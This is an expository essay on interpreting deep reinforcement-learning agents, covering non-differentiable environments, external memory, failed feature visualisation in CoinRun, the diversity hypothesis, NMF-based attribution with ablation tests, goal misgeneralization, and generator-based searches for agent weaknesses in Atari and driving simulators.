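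A step like this one occurs wherever a program compares two numbers. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats comparisons as step functions and says their derivatives are well defined almost everywhere but "uninformative", because they are zero and so block backpropagation. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) says that when a program has two branches, gradient methods may be able to learn what happens in each branch, but the condition that chooses between them never contributes to the gradient.

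An experiment in *Compile Once, Differentiate Everywhere* (2026) shows that this can stop a search completely. The program returns $\beta x$ when $x$ is below a threshold $\alpha$ and $\gamma x$ otherwise, and gradient descent had to recover all three constants from examples. The true threshold was 1, but the search started at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha$ never moved in any of the ten runs. The program ended up fitting a single straight line to data that came from two.

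Measuring the derivative by hand does not help if the change in $s$ is small. Raising $s$ from 0.4 to 0.41 and rerunning the toy loop gives a derivative of −0.5 again. Raising it to 0.6 turns the lamp on and increases $h_2$ by 0.9. The researcher therefore needs to try one or more larger changes, which is a search rather than a gradient method.

A common fix is to replace the step with a smooth curve. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) adds softened operations to two differentiation libraries. One of the curves it uses is the S-shaped $1/(1 + e^{-x/\tau})$, which is steeper for smaller $\tau$. If the lamp's brightness follows this curve with $x = a_1 - 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the derivative at $s = 0.4$ becomes about +1.6 and points towards the threshold. With $\tau = 0.01$, the curve is practically flat at that distance from the threshold, and the derivative is −0.5 again. The softening therefore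 has to be wide to be useful, but it then makes the lamp glow faintly after a weak press, which the lamp in the agent's environment does not do.

### Four meanings of "not differentiable"

People may call an environment non-differentiable because of quite different problems, and solving one of them may not solve the others.

**Code without derivatives.** An ordinary simulator computes the next state but not the gradients, even though the function it computes may be smooth. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) distinguishes differentiable simulators from standard ones by the component that calculates gradients. Someone could add this component by rewriting the simulator with software that records each operation and differentiates it. Otherwise, the researcher has to estimate the gradients by changing one input number at a time.

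**Discrete states and sudden jumps.** Some quantities in a game are discrete. A door is open or shut, and a pixel on an Atari screen has one of at most 128 colours, so neither can change by an arbitrarily small amount. Other quantities vary smoothly, but the game compares them with a threshold. A character's position in CoinRun can change by tiny amounts, but the character either touches the buzzsaw or doesn't. The derivative of that outcome with respect to position is zero on both sides of the threshold and undefined at it. A faithful rewrite of the code would have the same zero derivatives.

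Physical simulations have the same difficulty when objects touch. *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* describes contacts as inherently discontinuous. Shu and colleagues add that even a valid derivative on one side of a contact may not point in a useful direction for reaching the other side. A gripper that just misses a cup is in the same situation as the toy agent at $s = 0.4$.

**Sampled discrete actions.** Here the gradient stops on the agent's side of the loop, between the network's probabilities and the action. Suppose the network gives jumping a probability of 0.70. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent jumps if the number is below 0.70. If the draw is 0.35, raising the probability to 0.71 doesn't change the action, so the derivative along this run is zero. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) defines the gradient of a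 sampling operation as zero.

The probability of jumping still affects a neuron's average later activation. If that activation is 1 after a jump and 0 otherwise, its average equals the probability of jumping, so the derivative of the average with respect to that probability is 1. Backpropagation along a single run misses this derivative, but score-function estimates recover it from many runs.

The gradient stops here because the actions are discrete. Randomness alone would not stop it. Heess and colleagues write a random continuous action as $a = \mu + \sigma\xi$, where the network supplies $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and the noise $\xi$ comes from outside. With the noise fixed, a small change in $\mu$ changes the action by the same amount, so the derivative exists. A discrete action still jumps from one option to another when the noise is fixed. Always taking the most probable action doesn't remove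 the jumps, because the choice changes only when a different action becomes the most probable.

**Real systems with no known equations.** When a robot arm pushes a cup slightly harder, the cup usually moves slightly further, so the process may be smooth, but there is no program to differentiate. The researcher also cannot put the cup and the arm back exactly where they were to try a small variation, whereas the Atari software can restore a saved game. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2021) notes that a realistic simulation may not exist for an agent in the real world, and that a proprietary simulator may not be freely available for experiments.

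CoinRun and the Atari games have all of the first three problems. Rewriting CoinRun in an automatic differentiation library would provide the missing derivatives for smooth motion, but it would not change the collisions or the sampled button presses.

### Memory outside the agent

The environment matters more when an agent keeps information in it. An agent might walk along the left wall because it saw a certain sign, and later turn left because it is at the left wall. Its position then serves as a memory of the sign. *Saliency as causality* uses "external memory" for any cause that flows through the environment. The term is more useful if it covers only information that the agent leaves in the environment by acting and reads back later by observing. The light switch becomes external memory in this sense once the agent looks at the lamp to tell whether it has already pressed the switch.

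Biologists call a related idea stigmergy, a term Grassé introduced in 1959 to explain how termites coordinate their building through the traces they leave. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, an early application of the idea in reinforcement learning, adds memory bits to the environment, along with actions that change them. The agent sees the bits as part of its observation. In one task, a single bit is enough. The agent sets it on reaching the unloading place, then goes right while the bit is set and the loading place is not in view.

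Those bits were put there by design, but Déletang and colleagues showed that an agent can find its own place in the environment to store information. They built a T-shaped maze in which a tile of grass or sand at the start indicates whether the reward is at the left or the right end. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it can no longer see the cue when it has to turn. They tested two agents, one with an LSTM as internal memory and one that was a convolutional network with no internal memory.

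Both agents solved the task. The agent without memory turned the correct way with a probability of 0.990 after grass and 0.977 after sand, and the LSTM agent did so with a probability of 0.996 after either. Both moved early to the side of the corridor where the reward would be, so an observer could not tell which one remembered the cue. The experimenters then pushed each agent to the opposite wall near the end of the corridor. The LSTM agent went back and still reached the reward with a probability of 0.996, but the other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after grass and 0.004 after sand. It had been using the nearest wall as its memory of the cue, and the push changed which wall was nearest.

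The memory route contributes nothing in the convolutional agent, so the cue affects the final turn only through an action, a position and a new frame. If a researcher recorded a run and computed the gradient of the turn with respect to the frame that shows the cue, holding the later frames fixed, the gradient would be exactly zero, even though the cue decides nearly every run.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure such effects. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that some other observation occurred earlier, as a folded page corner shows that someone has read that far. An agent "externalizes memory" if it would need more internal capacity to perform as well without the artifacts. They measure capacity by the number of trainable weights, so "memory" here covers more than the recall of particular events.

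The agents searched for a goal on a 13 by 13 grid and received a reward only when they reached it. Some versions of the grid had a visible path on the ground. When the shortest path was visible, a simple linear agent with 16 weights per action collected more reward than one with 64 weights that saw no path. However, the agents did not make these fixed paths themselves, and a visible path is useful to any agent. Random paths and geometric landmarks also helped in some comparisons, which suggests that part of the benefit may come from telling places apart.

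In the version closest to external memory in the narrow sense, the agent left a fading trail wherever it walked, and the reward did not depend on the trail. The trail seemed to raise the total reward at nearly every agent size, but the test for externalised memory was statistically significant at only one, 256 weights per action. Martin and colleagues tested only linear agents here, because the deep network they used elsewhere did not learn to perform well. So the evidence that agents spontaneously use their own traces is still modest. The maze experiment is more convincing, since the push shows directly where the information was.

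### Why an unrealistic frame erases it

Feature visualisation replaces a real frame with an optimised one. If the agent stores information in the environment, it may read that information from the real frame. In their slides, Chiswick and colleagues list as a difficulty that visualisations may be unrealistic, and they point out that an unrealistic image destroys the memory encoded in the environment.

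When the convolutional agent is halfway down the maze corridor, the only trace of the grass tile is the wall at the agent's left. An image that gradient ascent has built from noise might contain no wall, or fragments of wall on both sides. A neuron may respond strongly to this image, but the response cannot depend on the cue, because nothing in the image represents it. The researcher learns how the neuron reacts to certain shapes, but not the history that gives those shapes their meaning to the agent.

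The researcher can compute the agent's action on an optimised frame but also cannot run the game forward from it. The environment needs a state $s_t$ to produce the next frame, and there may be no state that renders as the optimised frame.

Optimising a whole sequence of frames doesn't solve this by itself. For a recurrent agent, backpropagation through time gives a gradient for every frame, and ascent can change all of them at once. In the switch example, if both frames can take any value between 0 and 1, the best choice is $o_1 = 0$ and $o_2 = 1$, which gives $h_2 = 1$. That sequence shows a lamp coming on although the agent, having seen 0, did not press the switch. The loop can never produce this sequence, and the values of $h_2$ it can produce stay below 0.75. Each frame looks fine by itself, but in a realistic sequence each frame must also follow from the previous one and from what the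 agent did.

### What backpropagation still covers

Within one timestep, the gradient of any neuron with respect to the current frame is as exact as in a classifier, provided the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ is held fixed. With frame stacking, the gradient reaches every frame in the stack, with the frames treated as independent inputs.

Backpropagation through time is just as exact on the memory route. It gives the effect of an earlier frame on a later neuron, assuming that every frame in between stays as recorded. For the LSTM agent in the maze, this gradient could help to show whether and where the network stores the cue. The assumption would hold for a recurrent network watching a recorded film, but an agent's actions affect the frames that follow. The AI Safety Camp team therefore claims only, in its summary, that gradient methods cannot give a *complete* picture of how inputs cause activations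 at later timesteps.

The effect through memory is a real part of the total, but its size and sign don't limit the effect through the environment, as in the earlier example where memory contributed −0.5 to a total of +0.9. A strong gradient from an old frame shows that the hidden state carries something from that frame. A zero gradient rules out internal memory only near that one run, and the agent may still have stored the same information by walking to the left-hand wall. Restricting the question to a single frame avoids these problems, although single-frame visualisations often fail in agents for reasons unrelated to the environment.

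## A second obstacle: visualisation often fails on a single frame

In 2020 Jacob Hilton and four co-workers tried gradient ascent on an agent without memory, and it failed almost completely. The gradient of a neuron with respect to the current frame is exact in such an agent, so the method should have worked as it does in a classifier. A differentiable version of the game would not have helped, because their search never ran the game.

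### Clouds of colour

Hilton's team trained a convolutional network on CoinRun for about 2 billion timesteps, until it failed only about one level in 200. They used the original version of the game, with the velocity squares, and left out recurrence to avoid having to visualise several frames at once. The network had five convolutional layers and ten output neurons, one for the value function and nine for the actions. They also designed it to suit gradient methods. For example, it shrinks the image by merging blocks of positions that don't overlap, which avoids one source of checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

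They then ran the same procedure on this network and on InceptionV1. In the first layer, which only computes weighted sums of nearby pixels, the two networks gave comparable pictures. In deeper layers, InceptionV1 still gave detailed patterns, while the CoinRun network gave clouds of colour with nothing recognisable.

The team worked through most of the known remedies:

- **Random shifts.** They made the shifts between steps larger and smaller. Rotating and rescaling made less sense, because the game never shows its scenes tilted or enlarged.
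- **A colour penalty.** The clouds tended towards extreme colours such as pure red or cyan, so the team penalised large activations in the first layer. The strongly coloured area shrank, but the pictures were no clearer.
- **Other targets.** They tried directions instead of single neurons. They also tried caricatures, in which the search looks for an image whose activations match those of a chosen real image as strongly as possible. Caricatures are often among the easiest visualisations to get working.
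- **Different training.** They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, and added noise to the frames, both pixel by pixel and in larger blotches. They also experimented briefly with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

None of this noticeably improved the pictures.

### Mixed results on Atari

Christian Rupprecht's group had already found activation maximisation unhelpful on Atari agents, but other attempts went somewhat better. In *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Such, Madhavan and colleagues released trained agents for 55 games, along with software for inspecting them. They synthesised inputs for two kinds of agent, DQN (the Deep Q-Network) and its more elaborate successor, Rainbow. Each network receives a stack of four greyscale frames of 84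 by 84 pixels, and they optimised all four together, starting from noise. For most images, random shifts were the only regularisation needed. For some, they added further regularisers and tuned their strength by hand.

First-layer neurons in Seaquest gave patterns like those of edge detectors. Such and colleagues could make out the seabed and the submarine's position in the image from one of Rainbow's output neurons, which estimates the probability of a low return. They could not interpret the images from DQN's outputs. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one of the three Rainbow neurons they show seems to respond to the lanes. In Pong, images from both agents contained vertical lines and small ball-like objects, though Such and colleagues caution that these need further checking.

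That checking relied on real frames. For one Rainbow neuron in Seaquest, the synthetic image contained objects that blink from one frame to the next. The software also searched recorded play for the patches that activated the neuron most, and these showed the submarine blinking just before it ran out of air. Another neuron's synthetic image was hard to interpret, and only the recorded patches suggested that the neuron responds when the submarine nears the surface. So the method can work on a game-playing network, but a few examples judged by eye don't show how often it does.

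### Shortcuts through the pixels

Hilton's team suspected that the visual task in CoinRun is too easy. A buzzsaw looks much the same every time, so the network can recognise it from a small pattern of pixels that nothing else in the game shares. This works reliably on real frames, but gradient ascent soon produces images unlike any real frame, and among those the same detector may respond to countless patterns that look like nothing recognisable.

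Some of the network's mistakes fit this account. At one point the value function jumped from 95% to 98% for a single timestep because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. At another it dropped from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw. The network's reliance on the image was also very concentrated. In one frame, ten combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the attribution to the value function.

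The retraining with random graphics is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because varied graphics should have helped if uniform ones were the cause. The team's answer is that simple shortcuts still solve the modified game. That may well be right, but it is difficult to test without an independent measure of how much vision a game requires. The team left the cause of the failure as an open question.

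Later experiments in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) support the same conclusion. Filan trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun from two successive frames. The reward is 10 when the character reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. One network was accurate on real play, with a mean squared error of 0.046 on new data, against 0.92 for always guessing the average. Filan used the Fourier method to find frames with the highest predicted reward. The results looked mostly random, with patches of pink in the first frame turning cyan in the second. Their predicted rewards were between 200 and 1,200.

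A plain pink frame followed by a plain cyan one did not score highly, so the colours alone did not explain these predictions. Scrambling the pixels of the synthetic frames cut the predictions to between 2 and 18, so the arrangement of the pixels also mattered, though no person could see a pattern in it. When the search started from a real transition with a predicted reward of about 10, eight steps raised the prediction to 50 and blurred the area around the character and the coin. After 128 steps the prediction had reached 1,401, and random-looking pixels filled nearly all of both frames.

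The early blurring suggests that the gradient at first pointed to the right part of the picture. Adversarial training also seems to have helped more here than in Hilton's brief attempt. Afterwards, the synthetic images had yellow pixels where the coin had been and a smudge resembling the character. These networks are a useful comparison because they predict rewards rather than act, so the calculation does not depend on an agent's actions.

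### The diversity hypothesis

Gradient ascent failed, but Hilton's team used recorded frames to find directions they could interpret. Nearly all of these were in the third of the five convolutional layers, where the network locates objects such as coins and enemies. CoinRun's level generator also rearranges these objects. The graphics hardly vary, and the early layers seemed to hold memorised colour combinations. The game's rules are few and fixed, and the late layers seemed to hold mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

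This led the team to the diversity hypothesis, that a network tends to develop interpretable features for one level of abstraction, such as objects, if its training data vary enough at that level, and only if they do. The reason for the "only if" half is that a network that can succeed by memorising does not need to learn features that generalise. The team meant the "if" half more loosely, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

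To test it, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two networks for each. Two researchers independently judged eight features per network, asking whether each feature focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the value function made sense. Each cell in the table gives the results for the two networks.

| Training levels | Unseen levels solved | Interpretable, rater 1 | Interpretable, rater 2 |
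|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 53%, 15% | 9%, 4% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 23%, 14% | 9%, 6% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 11%, 15% | 10%, 21% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 45%, 24% | 26%, 45% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 90%, 54% | 56%, 73% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75%, 90% | 90%, 84% |
| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 91%, 96% | 70%, 78% |

Averaged over raters and networks, the share of features rated interpretable rose from 20% with 100 training levels to 84% with 100,000. Every network solved more than 99% of its own training levels, so poor play in training does not explain the low interpretability. With 100 levels, the value function rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised the number of timesteps left, and the network's features focused on irrelevant background objects.

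The ratings are noisy, though. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater called 53% of the features interpretable and the other 9%. The raters didn't know the number of training levels but could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value function. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which biases the result towards that trend. Hilton's team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. Also, from 100 to 1,000 levels, performance on unseen levels improves by about ten percentage points, but the features become no easier to interpret.

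The hypothesis does not fully explain the clouds of colour either, because they appeared even in the network trained on the full variety of levels, at the layer where its features were interpretable. The team suggested that gradient ascent fails there because the gradient must pass back through the early layers, which did not have to process visual variety during training. Using recorded frames avoids this problem because no gradient has to pass back through those layers.

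Later work bears on the hypothesis mostly indirectly. A master's project at the University of Cape Town examined a network of similar size trained on unlimited levels of Heist, a Procgen maze game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it can reach a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths, although one might expect a separate channel for each object after training on so many levels. Regions of strongly negative activation marked places the agent had yet to visit. The researcher could make sense of these patterns by following them over whole rollouts, but a picture that maximises such a channel would show only one end of its range and miss the negative signals. The project did not vary the number of levels, so it neither confirms nor refutes the trend in the table.

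### Recorded frames instead of synthetic ones

The substitute that worked for Hilton's team combines dataset examples with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a way of summarising a large table of non-negative numbers by a few recurring patterns. They sampled a few thousand frames at wide intervals from the agent's play and recorded one layer's activations. They arranged these in a matrix $A$ with one row for each position in each frame and one column for each channel. ReLU activations are never negative, so NMF can look for an approximation

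$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0,$$

where $H$ has only a few rows. Each row of $H$ is a direction, and $W$ gives the strength of each direction at each position.

Suppose three positions have the activations $(4, 2, 0)$, $(2, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 3)$ in three channels. Two directions reproduce them exactly: $(2, 1, 0)$, with strengths 2, 1 and 0 at the three positions, and $(0, 0, 1)$, with strengths 0, 0 and 3. The first two channels rise and fall together, so NMF combines them into one direction. For each direction, the software then picks the frames and positions where it is strongest, limits how often it uses any one position, and cuts out the surrounding patches for a person to label.

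The team's labels for 16 directions in the third layer included a coin, a buzzsaw, the left edge of a box, and an agent or enemy moving right. Some labels were less clear, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and one had a question mark. Every patch comes from a frame that the agent saw, so any external memory in it is intact, and the researcher can look up the events that led to that frame.

CoinRun frames, unlike photographs, have a partly fixed layout. The velocity squares are always in the top left corner, and coins never appear in the left half. A channel can therefore respond to unrelated things in different positions. To detect this, the team fixed each position in turn and found the frame with the strongest response there, again limiting repeats. They then assembled the patches into a single picture laid out like a game frame. For the coin direction, this picture showed coins on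 the right and a white velocity square in the top left corner, so the direction also responds when the character is running right at full speed.

A strong response does not mean that the network makes use of it. The team therefore found that NMF worked better on attributions to the value function than on activations. If $a$ is the layer's activations and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value, the attribution is

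$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha.$$

This averages the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations, then multiplies each entry by its activation. For example, with a single activation of 3 and $F(a) = \max(0, a - 1)$, the gradient at the end of the path is 1. Multiplying that gradient by the activation gives 3, although $F$ rises only from 0 to 2. The gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 afterwards, so its average is two thirds and the attribution is 2, which matches the rise in $F$. In general, the attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. They can be negative, so the team separated the positive and negative parts before applying NMF.

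### Testing the labels by editing the network

Labels that people assign by looking at patches might be wrong, so Hilton's team tested two of them by removing the direction from the network. If $v$ is the direction, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

deletes the part of the activations that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by $P$, so that the later layers no longer received that part. If the label "buzzsaw" is right, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before.

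They tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while losses to enemies and other causes hardly changed. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Losses to right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn round.

For comparison, the team ran the original network on a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, where it lost 32.20% of levels to them. By that measure, the edit made the agent about 39% blind to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure raised this to roughly 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have ways of detecting buzzsaws outside the labelled direction. The label was correct but incomplete, and the test measured how much it covered, which none of the visualisations could have done.

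### The moved coin

The coin direction was not tested this way, and a different experiment raised doubts about it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

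Another paper, *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and reports that its agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. It suggests the small advantage comes from avoiding hazards better, since the agent ran straight past the coin.

CoinRun's generator varies almost everything about a level but always puts the coin at the end, so training did little to make the agents distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents' behaviour improved greatly when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere. These results are broadly consistent with the diversity hypothesis, but the experiments measured behaviour, not how interpretable the features were.

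Langosco and colleagues also compared the value function's output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The policy followed a different rule from the value function. When they made the end wall permeable, the value peaked just before the wall, but the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. An explanation of the value function may therefore fail to explain what the same agent does.

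The team also ran Hilton's published network on the modified levels, and it ignored the coin just as theirs did. Yet this network had a direction labelled "coin", which tended to raise the value in ordinary levels. When the team applied Hilton's tools to frames with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. No single direction picked out coins any more, and some directions mixed them with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

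Hilton accepted the behavioural result but raised several points about the interpretation. The modified game was based on the Procgen version, which lacks the velocity squares, so its frames differed from his network's training frames in more than the coin. The team had also used the new frames both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions, so the coin direction might still have mattered a little without being strong enough for the method to select it. If its attribution had really fallen, either the direction was responding less to the coin or the later layers were using the direction less, and he thought both were probably happening.

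His last point is that dataset examples in general show only the most extreme cases, so a feature that gives coins a small weight may still have coins in most of its examples. Suppose a direction responds with 1.0 to the end wall and adds 0.1 for a coin. In ordinary levels the two appear together, so the strongest responses are all 1.1, and every example contains a coin. A person would reasonably label the direction "coin", although the wall accounts for ten elevenths of the response. Hilton had seen something similar in his own results. Every example for the direction labelled "buzzsaw obstacle or platform" contained a buzzsaw, but during play the direction often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw near them.

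Attribution also has trouble with such pairs. If the value should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add one for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The result would be the same on every ordinary level. To find out which the network does, someone has to show it the coin or the wall on its own. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, includes the question of whether researchers could build on Hilton's techniques to predict the agent's failure before anyone moves the coin.

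## Optimising single frames with a generative model

Recorded frames are always realistic, but they only show situations the agent has already met. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted new situations that still look like the game. They first tried gradient ascent on the pixels with a DQN agent trained on Atari, penalising total variation and blurring, shifting, rotating, rescaling and cropping the image between steps. The resulting images all satisfied the target but looked nothing like the game. They concluded that the agent's features are too simple to rebuild a frame from, which is close to the explanation Hilton's team gave for CoinRun. They then turned to the strongest remedy from work on image classifiers, which is to search through the latent vectors of a generator.

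### Training the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues collected 10,000 frames by letting the trained agent play, with one action in ten chosen at random for variety. They then trained a VAE with latent vectors of 100 numbers on these frames. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

A plain VAE tends to lose small objects. The agent's input is 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 in all. If the ball in Pong covers four of them, a reconstruction without the ball is wrong in only 0.06% of the frame, so leaving it out hardly raises the loss. But an agent that cannot see the ball cannot play Pong. Rupprecht and colleagues therefore weighted each pixel's error by the agent's saliency. If $\hat{s}$ is the reconstruction of frame $s$, the first part of the loss is in essence

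$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_i w_i\,(\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2, \qquad w_i = \frac{|\partial \pi / \partial s_i|}{\sum_j |\partial \pi / \partial s_j|}.$$

The weights come from guided backpropagation, a variant of backpropagation that passes only positive signals back through each ReLU. If the four ball pixels carry half the total weight, leaving out the ball adds as much to the weighted error as getting every other pixel wrong by the same amount. In Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies.

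The second part compares the agent's outputs on the original and on the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \lVert A(s) - A(\hat{s}) \rVert^2.$$

For a DQN agent, $A(s)$ is a list of Q-values, one per action. Each Q-value estimates the future reward if the agent takes that action now. This term penalises a reconstruction that looks right to a person but makes the agent react differently.

The third part is the usual VAE penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution of latent vectors is from a 100-dimensional standard normal distribution. Because of this penalty, a random draw from the standard normal normally decodes into a plausible frame. The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_p + 0.001\,\mathcal{L}_a + 0.0001\,\mathcal{L}_{KL}$.

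### Searching for a frame

Both networks now stay fixed. The search adjusts a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each latent entry, and so ends with a small family of frames from which the researcher can draw several samples. It uses gradient descent to minimise an energy,

$$E(\mu, \sigma) = T\big(A(g(\mu, \sigma, z))\big) + \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

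where $g$ is the decoder, $z$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The target $T$ is low when the frame has the property that the researcher wants. The KL term keeps the search in the region where the decoder learned to produce frames. The gradient passes back through the agent and the decoder, and no part of this path goes through the game.

Several of the targets need the largest or smallest Q-value. An ordinary maximum passes a gradient to one action only, so Rupprecht and colleagues used a smooth version,

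$$M(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i\, e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

which approaches the true maximum as $\beta$ grows. For Q-values of 1, 5 and 2 and $\beta = 1$, it gives about 4.8. The corresponding minimum, $m(q) = -M(-q)$, gives about 1.3. With these two quantities the researcher can ask for different kinds of frame:

- **Low value.** The search lowers $M$. If even the best action has a low Q-value, the agent expects to do badly whatever it does.
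- **High value.** The search raises $m$, so that even the worst action looks good.
- **One good and one bad action.** The search raises $M - m$, which finds moments when the choice matters most.
- **A chosen action.** The search raises the Q-value of, say, moving left.

Other targets use the sum of all the Q-values, which reflects what the agent would expect from acting at random. (The paper's formulas do not all have the sign that a minimising search needs, but its descriptions make the directions clear.)

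The generated frames are easy to interpret. In the fighting game Kung Fu Master, optimising for one good and one bad action produced frames of enemies closing in from both sides while the player's health was low. The same settings gave recognisable frames in about 50 Atari games. They also worked for an agent trained with a different algorithm, ACKTR, whose Seaquest frames showed low oxygen or enemies nearby.

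All these targets are outputs of the agent. Gradients can be computed just as well for hidden neurons, so $T$ could also be the negative activation of one of them, as in Nguyen's work on classifiers. Rupprecht and colleagues did not try this. A reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of AI alignment research, thought it would be interesting to see whether such methods can reveal anything about an agent's internals.

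### Playing from reconstructions

To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues used the VAE to encode and decode each real frame as the agent played, and showed the agent only the reconstruction. If the reconstruction keeps everything the agent needs, the score should not change. The table gives average scores over 20 runs.

| What the agent saw | Pong | Atlantis | Q\*bert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
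| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| VAE with saliency weighting only | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| VAE with the full loss | 14 | 109 | 31 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning to losing with the plain VAE, and the full loss completely restored its performance. In Q\*bert, the agent still lost more than half its score with the full loss. The generator for that game evidently omits something the agent relies on, which will be hard to identify by searching through the generator.

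The test also covers only latent vectors that come from real frames. The search can move to vectors that no real frame produces, and these may not decode properly even if the agent plays well from reconstructions.

A generator might also reproduce its training frames. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each generated driving scene with its nearest training frame and counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. In 73% of the samples, more than a fifth of the pixels were different, although the road, buildings and sky have much the same layout in every scene. So the generator does more than copy, but the count doesn't distinguish a new situation from a blurred or impossible one, since all of these change pixels.

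### Two flaws, and how the evidence for them holds up

Rupprecht and colleagues generated Seaquest frames that maximised the Q-value of each action. Many of the frames showed a low oxygen meter, whichever action they had chosen. A submarine that is almost out of air should go up, so these frames are poor examples of when to go down or fire. The researchers inferred that the agent had not learned that surfacing was important. When they ran the agent several times, it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions.

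The low meters may have another cause. An agent that keeps suffocating is often short of air, so its 10,000 frames probably contain many low meters, and the generator would then draw them often under any target. Frames drawn at random from the generator, with no target, would help to tell the two explanations apart. The conclusion about the agent holds either way because the rollouts confirmed it. Rupprecht and colleagues concede that someone could have found the flaw in the recorded frames, but say that looking at a handful of samples is much easier.

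They found the second flaw in an agent trained in a driving simulator they had built. In the training town, pedestrians crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. The agent's input was four successive images in which colour marks the type of object, such as car, person or road. They then searched for states of low value. The 16 samples they show contain other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They suspected that the agent did not recognise the danger to pedestrians, and when they moved it to a town where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over.

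The images are weaker evidence here than they seem, because the generator learns from what the agent encounters, and people hardly ever stepped in front of a car in the first town. The generator may have been unable to generate that scene even if the agent would have given it a very low value. The absence of pedestrians could therefore reflect either the agent's values or the generator's training data. The test drive again resolves this ambiguity. Rupprecht and colleagues had also designed the two towns to see whether their method could find this kind of problem, so they knew where to look. When they probed another driving agent, trained on ordinary pedestrians, for the brake action, they noticed that it braked on empty roads.

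The reviewer in the Alignment Newsletter liked the paper but objected that its evidence of usefulness was entirely qualitative. That seems fair, because although rollouts confirmed two suspicions raised by the images, nobody counted how many such suspicions turn out to be wrong or compared the method with watching the agent for an hour.

### What the generator can hide or add

The DQN agent never learned a meaningful policy for the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, but the frames generated for that game still look reasonable. Their realism comes from the generator, so a realistic frame is no evidence that the agent has learned to recognise anything in it.

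The saliency weighting makes the generator reconstruct objects that affect the agent's output more accurately than the rest. That helps if the researcher wants to know what the agent reacts to. But an object that the agent wrongly ignores, such as a pedestrian, may drop out of the pictures, and the researcher then has to notice its absence. The saliency weights may also be a poor record of what the agent uses. Rupprecht and colleagues mention findings that saliency methods can produce believable maps for networks with random weights. They argue that this matters less here because they use saliency only to focus the reconstruction, not to explain behaviour.

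The term that matches the agent's outputs could instead add things to the frame, because it rewards any pixels that produce the right outputs, whether or not a person can see why. A decoder could satisfy it by drawing the Pong ball more sharply, or by adding a faint background pattern that the agent mistakes for a ball, much like an adversarial example. Either would explain why adding this term raised the Pong score from 4 to 14. The term's small weight, 0.001, and the ordinary-looking frames make the sharper ball more plausible, but the score can't rule out the faint pattern.

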